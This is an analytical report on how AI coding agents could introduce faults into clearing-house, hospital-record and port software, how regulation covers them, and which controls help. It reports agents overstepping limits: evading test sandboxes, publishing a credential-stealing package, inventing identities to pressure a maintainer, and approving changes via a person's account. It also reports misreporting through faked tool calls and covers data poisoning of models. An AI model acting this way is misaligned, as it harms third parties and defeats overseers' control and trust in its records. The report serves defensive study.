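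The largest models learned from about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of that text, a share used in earlier work, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

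This is a solid laboratory result, but it concerns a much simpler harm than a hidden change to a payment program. Users can see when a model produces gibberish. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behavior such as writing flawed code, which earlier research had found harder to achieve. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened the effect. An attacker also can't be sure that a supplier will include the planted pages in its training data.

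An attacker trying to reach a clearing house this way would need the model to recognize a particular kind of code, write a fault that helps the attacker and otherwise behave normally. That behavior would have to survive all the supplier's later training, and the faulty code would have to pass the operator's review and tests. Designing such a fault would be very hard for a stranger posting on the web, who has never seen the netting program. Someone who helps adapt a model to a bank's private data is a more plausible threat, because that person would know much more and this later training stage uses far less data. No public experiment has shown the full sequence from planted document to altered financial software.

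### AI agents and real open-source software

In late July 2026, AISI tested whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against misuse switched off, took the other two.

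In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, according to Scientific American. The attempts failed. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison, AISI said that to the best of its knowledge nobody suffered real-world harm, and that it was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

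The test conditions made these actions more likely than they would be in ordinary use. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with internet access and the misuse filters off, and the agents' task was to break into something. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", an apt comparison because a genie grants a wish by means its owner never wanted. Such behavior doesn't require the model to have a lasting plan of its own. Even so, AISI hadn't expected anything this severe, and it reported signs of possible deception.

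This case is the closest that an attacker, a supplier or an AI has come to the danger in question. The agent tried to change software that other people use by deceiving the person whose job was to reject bad changes.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

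In one of these incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before automated defenses removed it about an hour later. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for harmful code, and the package sent credentials from that system back to Claude (Willison, 2026).

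The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. Two of the three organizations hadn't noticed either, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). This suggests that an unauthorized change might also go unnoticed, though an intruder who only looks around is harder to spot than one who alters a payment.

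*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, from Mexico Business News, reports that the models had mistaken their environment for a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the three models each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The mistake makes the models look less hostile, but an agent that mistakes a real clearing system for an exercise, as Claude Opus 5 did with a developer's live database, could do the same harm as one that recognizes the system is real.

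The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was about one in 12. The two can't be compared directly, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose while Anthropic's were supposed to be sealed off. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate in ordinary coding, which nobody has measured. If that rate were one serious unauthorized step in 23,500 tasks, a company that gave agents a million tasks a year would see about 43 such steps.

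### From a test to a live system

The package and the pressured maintainer each show part of a route to critical software. In the first case, malicious code written by an AI ran on strangers' computers, but it was in a new package that hardly any operator would have had a reason to install. In the second, the agent targeted an existing project, whose users might have received the code in a normal update, but it failed to get the code accepted.

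To reach a hospital's record system, an agent would have to put malicious code into a software project that some part of the system depends on. The vendor would then have to install the new version before anyone found the code, and the code would have to run somewhere with access to patients' data. The NotPetya attackers completed most of these steps without AI, so an operator can't assume that an attack will fail because it needs this many steps.

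An operator's own coding agent wouldn't need such a long route, because it already works inside the operator's systems. It is unclear whether it would try anything similar when its job is to write software rather than break into it. At PocketOS, an agent with an ordinary task looked for other credentials when its own failed, so agents can overstep their permission without anyone asking them to attack. That agent made no known attempt to hide its actions.

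Some researchers worry about a worse case, in which a model acquires its own aims in training and hides them from its users. Such a model might leave small weaknesses in many programs and use them much later. None of the 2026 incidents is evidence of this, because the agents were pursuing the tasks their testers had set, though by methods the testers hadn't allowed. To harm a clearing house this way, a model would have to keep the same aim across thousands of separate coding sessions, most of which it doesn't remember, and write faults that escaped both its reviewers and checks against the clearing members' own records.

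After its review, Anthropic temporarily halted some of its AI training and tightened its security, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic could look for these incidents because it had kept transcripts of the runs. An operator without such records could not do the same.

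## What the law and supervisors require

Few laws require an operator to keep transcripts of what its coding agents did. Regulators wrote most of the rules for clearing houses, hospitals and ports before such agents existed, and the rules cover an agent's changes only because they cover all changes. Their strictness varies widely. A US clearing house must test a change before release and report a serious fault to its regulator at once, while a company that sells medical records software to US hospitals has no comparable federal duty, even if a fault kills a patient.

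Suppose a clearing house and a vendor of records software each ask an agent to speed up a slow program. In both cases, the new version skips any entry with an empty field but passes its tests because none of the test entries has an empty field.

The clearing house's program calculates margin from past prices, but it skips days when trading stopped early and nobody recorded the volume. Those were the most volatile days in the history, so the market looks calmer without them, and one large member's margin falls from $500 million to $470 million. The vendor's program now hides allergies recorded without a description of the reaction. If a patient's penicillin allergy was recorded that way, a doctor ordering amoxicillin doesn't see it and gets no warning.

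### The margin error at a US clearing house

The main US rule is Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in 2014 for exchanges, clearing agencies and a few other market institutions. It covers the systems that directly support clearing, including any that another company runs for the clearing agency. The clearing agency is therefore responsible for its margin program even if an AI agent wrote the code and Amazon owns the computers.

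The regulation requires written policies that include internal controls over changes and testing of every change before release. It doesn't specify who must review the code. A clearing house could argue that a second agent's review is enough, and the SEC would then have to decide whether the policies were "reasonably designed". A single bug isn't automatically a violation, because the duty is to have sensible policies and follow them.

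The SEC would probably hear about the fault once staff found it. A system that operates contrary to the clearing house's own rules has a "systems compliance issue", even if it never crashes. Staff must notify the SEC immediately once they have good reason to think one has occurred, and send a written notice within 24 hours, unless the effect was negligible. The 24 hours start when staff discover the fault, which could be a year after the release.

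Clearing agencies must also report material changes every quarter and give advance notice of changes that could affect their risks, as DTCC's subsidiaries did before their cloud move. These rules work when people know they are making such a change. Here, the staff thought they were making a program faster, so they had no reason to file anything.

A separate SEC rule on margin gives a better chance of catching the error. It requires a clearing agency to backtest its margin model every day by comparing the margin members deposited with what their positions then lost. Suppose the correct margin covers a member's losses on 99% of days and the agent's version covers them on only 98%. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed margin about five times instead of 2.5. But in the first 20 days, the chance of seeing at least one such loss rises only from 18% to 33%, so a month of results for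 one member is weak evidence. Combining results for all members gives more evidence, but not in proportion to the number of members, because one bad day in the market hits many of them at once.

The same rule requires someone free from the influence of the model's developers to validate the model at least once a year. This is the strongest independence requirement in either of the two cases, but it covers only the people involved, not the AI tools they use. A validator who relied on the same AI model as the developers could comply with the wording and still miss the same errors.

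In 2023 the SEC fined the Options Clearing Corporation, which clears US stock options, $17 million, partly because its stress tests hadn't followed the method in its SEC-approved rules. The SEC held the institution responsible in that case, which didn't involve coding agents.

The US rules resemble those of many other countries because they follow the same international principles. Two committees of central banks and securities regulators, CPMI and IOSCO, published the principles in 2012. The principles call for margin that covers at least 99% of likely losses, and for outsourced work to meet the same standard as work done in-house. They also set a goal of restarting critical systems within two hours of a disruption, but that goal doesn't address a program that keeps running with the wrong formula. The principles are not binding until national regulators put them into law.

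### DORA and the ECB's letter

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, clearing houses and most other financial firms since January 2025. It is more explicit than Regulation SCI about system changes, requiring firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every one. More detailed rules under the act require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it.

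It is unclear how the independence requirement applies to agents. If a bank's agent writes a change under one account and approves it under another, the bank's records may show two independent functions. Bashi AI's records looked like this when an agent approved changes through the technical lead's account. A supervisor could reasonably decide that two accounts used by the same model aren't independent, but the rules don't mention the case.

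Under DORA, a firm's board or equivalent body is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for complying with the act. Firms in the Cambridge survey most often preferred to decide responsibility for AI case by case. An EU bank can't decide responsibility for its own DORA compliance that way, though it may be able to recover some of its losses from a supplier.

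The ECB's July letter to banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), repeated that banks are "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology. *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (Linklaters, 2026), a law firm's note, says the ECB is using DORA in the letter. That seems right, since the letter ties its demands to requirements already in the act. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets also relied on existing law that month. Their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (ESAs, 2026) sets out actions that financial firms may take under it.

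In the letter, the ECB asks banks to fix flaws quickly while keeping systems stable, and to write these arrangements into their contracts with suppliers. It also asks boards to check whether they have enough staff and money for faster patching. It expects banks that use AI to look for flaws to assess the tool first and have people oversee it. The letter deals almost entirely with attacks, so it has little bearing on an honest mistake like the margin error.

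To give banks time for this work, Buch postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to some inspections. This is sensible if the same few specialists answer questionnaires and install patches, but supervisors will learn some things later, in a year when banks' software is changing unusually fast.

A firm might not have to report the margin error under DORA. It must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. But the thresholds for a major incident depend largely on effects such as how many clients were affected, how long a service was down and how much money was lost. If no member fails while margin is too low, the error may have cost nobody anything.

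The Bank of England warned in July that more frequent patching raises the risk of disruption if firms manage the changes badly, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The warning came four months before the outages in the United States.

### Guidance and questions about agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial regulators. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance, published on October 15, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The June draft had told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB replaced that line with a warning that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

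A manager can expect an experienced employee to ask what an empty field means, and can hold that employee responsible for not asking. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools. An agent that a bank approved in January may therefore behave differently or have different capabilities by June, even though nobody at the bank asked for the change.

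But a risk-based trigger would have helped at the clearing house only if someone had classified the speed improvement as risky. A rule requiring agents to ask before changing any margin code, however minor the change looked, would have worked better.

The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), has little legal force. It called its 12 practices a menu, not an international standard, and warned that following them wouldn't excuse a firm from complying with local law. The practices could still matter if national supervisors start asking firms why they ignored them.

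The US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have begun asking banks about AI agents, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times based on unnamed sources. They want to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace each decision and how they would shut an agent down. These questions also suit coding agents, but the inquiries focus on agents in areas such as cyber defense. As of October, the three regulators were still collecting answers and had not told banks what to do.

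According to the same report, the UK authorities plan to work with banks instead of adding requirements. Supervisors were also asking eurozone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and some firms still had significant gaps. A bank with such a gap might not know that an agent wrote a faulty change, or which model the agent was running.

### The hidden allergy

The best-known US law on health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patients' data for them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information.

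The hidden allergy doesn't break the duty to protect integrity, because the rule defines integrity as data that nobody has altered or destroyed "in an unauthorized manner". The vendor authorized this release, and the allergy is still in the database, though the doctor can't see it. Hospitals must reassess their security when their operations change, but the rule doesn't specifically require them to check a new version for clinical mistakes. They must also notify patients when someone improperly obtains or uses their data, which hasn't happened here.

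HIPAA's Security Rule requires ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold patients' data. It therefore deals more directly with a missing access log entry than with a missing allergy, although only the missing allergy is likely to kill anyone. In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter version of the rule, with a 15-day deadline for the most urgent patches, but had not adopted it a year later. A patching deadline wouldn't have exposed the fault that left out the allergy.

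Vendors of health record software take part in the federal certification program voluntarily, but hospitals lose some Medicare payments if they don't use certified software. At the start of 2026, the criteria still required the software to check for drug allergies before a doctor completes an order. A product that failed to show a warning when penicillin was ordered for a test patient allergic to it would not have passed.

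However, the test covers a limited set of invented patients, and a vendor doesn't have to repeat the whole test for each new release. If every test allergy includes a reaction, the agent's version passes. In December 2025, the health department also proposed dropping more than half of the program's criteria to reduce vendors' costs, so certification may soon cover less.

Passing a certification test can prove little about whether software works, as a case from before coding agents shows. In 2017 the health-records software vendor eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle claims by the US government. The government alleged that the company had typed the 16 drug codes needed for certification directly into its software, which otherwise couldn't retrieve every code it was supposed to. It also alleged that the software didn't reliably check for drug interactions. The settlement didn't establish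 liability, but it shows that a vendor can pay heavily when a certified product allegedly doesn't work. The case depended on alleged false statements, so an honest vendor misled by its coding agent would be in a different position.

US law requires medical-device makers to report malfunctions that might cause death or serious injury, but in 2016 Congress exempted most software that stores and displays health records. The Food and Drug Administration also doesn't regulate some decision-support software, such as drug-allergy alerts, as a device if the doctor can see the reason for the alert. This exemption assumes that a professional can judge the software's advice, so it works less well when a fault stops an alert from appearing and the doctor has no advice to judge.

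So if the patient dies, no general federal law requires the vendor to report the fault. Some states require hospitals to report serious medication errors, and a hospital may voluntarily share the case with a patient-safety organization. A second hospital using the same version might hear about it from Epic, a colleague or the news.

EU law will be stricter from March 2029, when the European Health Data Space regulation starts requiring makers of health record systems to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that cause a death.

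### Ports and freight companies

The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for medium and large organizations in important sectors, including hospitals, ports and shipping companies. Their managers must approve and oversee security measures, which must cover suppliers and software development. The organizations must give an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were late.

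Under NIS2, an incident can be a software fault as well as an attack. Suppose a port's new program drops the temperature settings for refrigerated containers, and the goods spoil. The port may have to report this, because data it relied on has become wrong and the losses may be severe enough to count as significant. But many road hauliers, freight forwarders and ordinary warehouses fall outside the sectors NIS2 lists, so the same mistake in a forwarder's software might go unreported.

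The closest US requirement is a Coast Guard rule that took effect in July 2025. It requires port facilities and US-flagged ships to report serious cyber incidents and to submit a cybersecurity plan by July 2027. But the rule defines a cyber incident as something that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority". An AI agent's faulty change falls outside that definition if the port approved it, because the approval gave the agent that authority.

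An agent that exceeds its instructions is a harder case. The agent at PocketOS used a valid token, but nobody had asked for the deletion. If an agent did something similar at a port, the port's lawyers could argue either way. Congress used the same phrase in a 2022 law that ordered much wider incident reporting for critical infrastructure. The agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rules, which may leave the same doubt in every sector.

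### Who supervises the AI supplier?

European financial supervisors can oversee some technology companies directly. Under DORA they list the providers that are critical to the financial system, then inspect them and make recommendations. They can fine a provider that refuses to give information, but they can't force it to follow the recommendations.

The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore buys it from a supervised host, but the bank can't learn from that supervision how a new version of Claude will treat an empty field. The authorities revise the list every year and could add an AI supplier if enough important firms came to depend on it.

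The UK has had similar powers since January 2025. They apply only to companies that the Treasury designates as critical third parties, and after a year it had designated none. Designation wouldn't relieve banks of their own responsibilities.

In the United States, the SEC may examine a service that another company performs for a major clearing house if the service is "integral" to its operation. A cloud host that runs the clearing house's netting program probably qualifies. A company whose model only helped write the program is less likely to qualify, since the program would keep running if that company disappeared. HIPAA applies to an AI supplier only when the supplier handles patients' data, so a hospital software vendor can keep its supplier outside HIPAA by giving the agent only code and invented records. This protects patients' privacy, but it also leaves health regulators with no reason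 to examine the model.

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. These duties apply to the model in general and don't require anyone to check the code it writes for a particular hospital.

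The act also has a stricter "high-risk" category that includes critical infrastructure, but few coding agents would fall into it. The infrastructure part covers AI intended as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Clearing houses, record systems and most port software aren't on that list, and an agent that writes a program usually isn't a component of that program. The EU has postponed the duties for this category until December 2, 2027.

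The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products sold in the EU, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027. The act probably also covers coding tools that programmers install. It doesn't cover programs that a clearing house writes only for itself, or errors that aren't security flaws, such as a wrong margin formula.

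US law requires less of AI suppliers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their most powerful models. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for such models, but these focus on catastrophes, and a $30 million margin error would be far too small to count as one.

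European officials also worry that the most important suppliers are foreign. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, called this a "strategic dependency", according to PYMNTS. It is difficult for European authorities to supervise a company that the US government can order to switch off a model the same evening, as happened with Fable.

### How the two cases differ

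| | Wrong margin at a US clearing house | Hidden allergy in a US hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to a regulator | The clearing house | Nobody clearly, for this kind of fault |
| Test before every release | Required | No general federal duty |
| Independent check | Validation of the margin model every year | Certification of the product, but not of every release |
| Report to a regulator | Immediately on discovery, unless the effect is negligible | Only under some states' laws |
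| Power to examine the AI supplier | Possible if its service is integral to clearing | Mainly over patients' data it handles |

The stricter rules apply to clearing, where the people affected are already better placed to notice an error and object. Clearing is regulated strictly because a failed clearing house could spread losses through the whole economy. Congress exempted health record software because it didn't want to slow improvements by treating every update as a new medical device. That concern is still valid, since hospitals also suffer when a vendor takes a year to fix something. But the exemption dates from a time when people wrote nearly all the updates and vendors shipped fewer of them.

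A duty to a regulator also doesn't determine who pays for a loss. If the large member fails with $30 million too little margin, the clearing house uses the member's other deposits and some of its own money, and the remaining members usually cover the rest. Those members could try to recover their losses, but clearing houses' rules often limit such claims to serious misconduct. The clearing house could seek damages from its AI supplier, but the supplier's standard contract will typically make the customer responsible for checking the code and limit damages to about a year's fees. A customer that pays $1 million a year could then recover about $1 million at most.

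The patient's family would probably sue the hospital and the doctor. Either might blame the vendor, but contracts for medical-record software have often shifted liability to the hospital, and US courts disagree about when software counts as a product whose maker is liable for defects. In Europe, a new product liability directive treats software as a product, and people injured by products sold from December 9, 2026 don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury and damaged property, but not the purely financial losses of a clearing house's members.

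Responsibility is hardest to assign when no single party made the choice. Suppose the hospital's own analyst had hidden the allergies by accepting a setting that Epic's build assistant suggested, and the assistant had suggested it because the AI supplier had updated the underlying model. The hospital, Epic and the AI supplier could each truthfully say that they never decided to hide an allergy. A court could still divide the damages among them. But each may wait for another to find the problem, and no federal regulator in the United States has a clear duty to look for it.

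The financial rules make the operator fully responsible, which gives regulators a clear point of contact and the operator a strong reason to check the software. But an operator may be held responsible for choices it had little power over. A large bank can demand records and notice of updates from its suppliers, while a small one may have to accept standard terms and still be just as liable.

### Bills and inquiries after the outages

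The November outages prompted a burst of activity in Congress, although Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had linked only the NSA's outage to patches for the PHP flaws. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could not make rules or punish anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings.

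This resembles the way governments investigate air crashes. Its advantage is that a vendor that hides its mistakes for fear of lawsuits might talk to such a board. But the board would need a majority vote to open a case, and it's doubtful that it would open one over a single patient's allergy.

The AI INSIGHT Act would help federal civilian agencies see which agents run on their networks, restrict each agent's access and switch it off. These measures are useful but wouldn't protect a private clearing house or hospital. The other two bills would confirm the Department of Homeland Security's responsibility for the technology sector and bring AI specialists into its cybersecurity agency.

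In a letter to Clayton, who also leads the White House's task force on advanced AI, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, called for strong security standards for agents that act on their own, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted intelligence specialists to challenge the official view that the outages were routine and to report by December 1. Early warning of a large patch would at least have let a hospital arrange extra staff. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies give their customers such warnings, but he said the government wasn't pressing them to do it.

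Several older bills concern AI suppliers. The American AI Security Act, introduced two days before the Microsoft outage, would require companies to let the NSA review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk. The review would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so a model that drops empty fields by mistake would pass. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a June bill that would require developers to report dangerous incidents, such as a model evading human oversight, within seven days. That might cover the AI agent that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, but not an ordinary coding mistake. The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, would bring AI companies and infrastructure operators together to write standards. These would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's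 *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the broader FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. It would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other companies' AI tools. The financial rules do the opposite, placing nearly all duties on the company using the tools. The two approaches could work well together, since developers can examine their models and the companies using them can examine their own software, but only if one of them must also check what the model does to that software.

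Any of these bills that don't pass by early January will lapse with the outgoing Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would let states keep stricter AI laws and would add audits for AI systems that help build new ones. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a group that plans to assess the causes of AI failures. Delia Ramirez, a Democrat seeking to lead oversight of homeland security in the new House, promises to investigate the government's handling of the outages and its cuts to the cybersecurity agency (Common Dreams, *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez*, 2026).

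## Measures that keep decisions with the operator, and what they cost

An operator can limit what coding agents are able to do to its software without waiting for Congress to act. It can require a second person's approval, restrict the agents' access, write its own tests, and keep enough skill to manage without AI. Each measure takes time or money and still leaves some way for the operator to lose control.

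### Approval by a second qualified person

This rule requires at least one person other than the requester to approve a change. It blocks a manager who wants to bypass the programmers, an attacker with one stolen account, and an agent acting alone.

A rule that authors can't approve their own work has to define who the author is. Otherwise a programmer could name the agent as the author and approve its work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person who directs the agent as the author. Under that definition, NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, requires someone other than that person to verify the work.

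The reviewer also has to be human. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for protecting software from tampering. At the highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to protected code, and it defines a trusted person as a human. But an organization may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, if no one person can change the robot's identity or code. A commercial coding agent would probably fail that condition, since its supplier can replace the model.

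At Bashi AI, an agent approved changes through a person's account. An operator can cheaply prevent this by requiring approvers to press a physical security key, but a person can still press it without reading the change.

The main cost is skilled labor. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research that developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their hours on review. For 200 programmers, that equals 20 to 30 full-time jobs. If agents double the number of changes and reviewers take the same care, review would take 40 to 60.

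Some evidence suggests that the time spent on review is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues cite research linking wider participation in review to fewer defects after release, although this may be because careful teams tend to have both. In their comparison, people were much better than agents at catching code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs.

### Does approval still mean anything at high volume?

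Monperrus calls having people review all the code that agents write a "dead end". The code looks right, the tests pass and a thorough check takes too long, so the reviewer approves. The operator then has a long queue and little assurance. This fairly describes what happened at the customer-support company, but the paper has no new data and oversells the alternative. It calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, whereas the best agent Yang and colleagues tested took about ten minutes per review, and they warn that agents' behavior varies.

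Bulda and Degtiarenko take nearly the opposite view, that developers in regulated firms shouldn't produce code faster than they can consciously review every part of it. That would keep approval meaningful, but the firm would give up much of the speed it bought the agent for.

Yang and colleagues would let agents work unattended only on narrow changes that can do little harm, and leave consequential decisions to an accountable person. Monperrus would also keep human approval for high-risk changes and regulated code, so the two proposals differ mostly in how many changes they treat as routine.

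Operators should choose which changes people review by what the code controls, because a dangerous change can look routine. The margin error at the invented clearing house, for example, began as a speed improvement. If 30 of the review team's 209 weekly changes touch margin, netting or access rights, spending an hour on each takes 30 of the team's 50 hours. The other 20 hours allow half an hour each for 40 more changes picked at random, which leaves 139 to agents. Some of those 139 will contain a decision that nobody at the operator made, but the team can estimate how many from the random sample.

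### Narrow permissions that expire

An operator can give an agent its own account, limit it to one codebase and make its access expire after two hours. Someone who steals the agent's credential then has at most two hours to use it, compared with up to a year for a year-long credential.

That wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent found another token when its own credentials failed. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) proposes running the agent in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can work freely. Passwords and keys stay outside, including the key for the agent's own AI service, since someone could trick the agent into leaking it.

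One weaker measure is to have a person approve each command, but most developers will probably give in sooner or later and choose "allow all". Lists of forbidden commands can also fail. Some agents that weren't allowed to run git, the program that tracks changes to code, reportedly ran it through a Python script. Agents follow written instructions only some of the time.

The container takes some effort to set up, and work stops when a task needs something that isn't inside. The best evidence for strict limits comes from accidents. Kiro could not have deleted a live environment at Amazon if its account had lacked permission to do so. But permissions don't restrict what the agent puts in a pull request, so a hidden fault can leave the container with the rest of the agent's work. The design also assumes that the AI supplier is honest.

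### Signed records of who or what made a change

SLSA (2025) added its rules for source code in version 1.2, released that November. At the second of four levels, the platform that stores the code must issue tamper-resistant records of who made each change, when, and which checks the platform enforced. At the third, it must enforce the organization's rules continuously. If someone switches off a required check, even briefly, the organization can claim that protection again only from a later version of the code. That would expose an agent that turned off a test to get its change accepted.

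These records identify accounts, so an agent that used a person's login would appear as that person. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) of JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software, propose a fuller record. It is a signed statement that would link each change to the agent sessions behind it and name the model, the tools and an accountable owner. An automatic gate would block a release if the statement was missing or broke the operator's rules. The statement must name an owner, but listing reviewers is optional, so an operator that wants reviewers listed would have to add that rule to its gate.

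A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the statement since it was signed, but Kainan and Hershman point out that the statement may still be false or incomplete. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) also warns against treating such a record as proof that a human authorized the change or that the system is safe.

An agent's own account is a poor source for the record of what it did. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the Hugging Face break-in that found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In the scientific software project, AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. An operator should therefore collect the log from the software around the agent and keep it where the agent can't edit it. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that even a perfect record can show where an agent came from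 but not why it acted as it did.

Records block a bad change only if a gate checks them. They are most useful after an operator finds a fault, because it can then look up every other change the same model made that month. Operators have to store the logs and keep them secure, since full logs may contain passwords or patients' data. Kainan and Hershman describe a design but report no results from using it.

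### Tests and proofs that the agent didn't write

Independent tests work against both mistakes and deliberately planted faults. Before the agent starts, staff who know the business write down the correct results and store them where the agent can't change them. In the payment deadline example, a test using the 15:58 message would have been enough to catch the fault.

Such people are scarce, but operators may be able to free up some of them. In the CloudBees survey that Bulda and Degtiarenko cite, 57% of technology leaders named reviewing, testing or deploying code as their main bottleneck, while 35% named writing it. Programmers who no longer write much code could write tests instead, if they know the business well enough.

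Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, whereas a formal proof shows mathematically that a program follows a stated rule for every possible input. A proof that the program never rejects a payment as late if it arrived before 16:00 would hold however long the queue was. It would also rule out a planted fault that rejects on-time payments as late when a particular bank sends an unusual message.

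The rule being proved still has to be the right one. Someone could prove that a clearing house always pays out exactly what it takes in, and the proof would hold even if C's debt were missing. A better rule is that each member's balance equals the sum of its own uncancelled trades.

Proving software correct has taken a great deal of labor. Researchers spent roughly 20 person-years proving about 8,700 lines of code in the core of the seL4 operating system, finishing in 2009. Proved code can be very reliable, though. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah fed millions of random programs to compilers and found hundreds of bugs, but none in the parts of the CompCert compiler that its makers had proved correct. Agents may greatly reduce the labor, because a small checking program can verify each step of a proof, whoever wrote it. A person would still have to read the rule being proved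 and decide whether it matches what the operator wants.

### Staged release with rollback

A hospital group with 20 sites can send a patch to one site, watch it for a day and then send it to the rest. If the sites are the same size, a bad patch reaches 5% of the group on the first day instead of all of it. The drawback is that the other 19 sites go without the patch for that day.

Suppose the patch has a 2% chance of breaking drug ordering, and any fault shows up on the first day. Suppose also that each unpatched site has a 0.1% chance of a break-in per day.

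| | All 20 sites today | One site today, 19 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sites a bad patch would break | 20 | 1 |
| Average number of outages | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Sites left unpatched for a day | 0 | 19 |
| Average number of break-ins that day | 0 | 0.019 |

On average, the staged release avoids 0.38 outages and adds 0.019 break-ins, so it is the better choice unless a break-in costs more than 20 times as much as an outage. In the invented figures for the public patient portal, a break-in costs 50 times as much as an outage, so the group should patch every portal at once. An internal ordering system is harder for outsiders to reach, so a day's delay is safer there.

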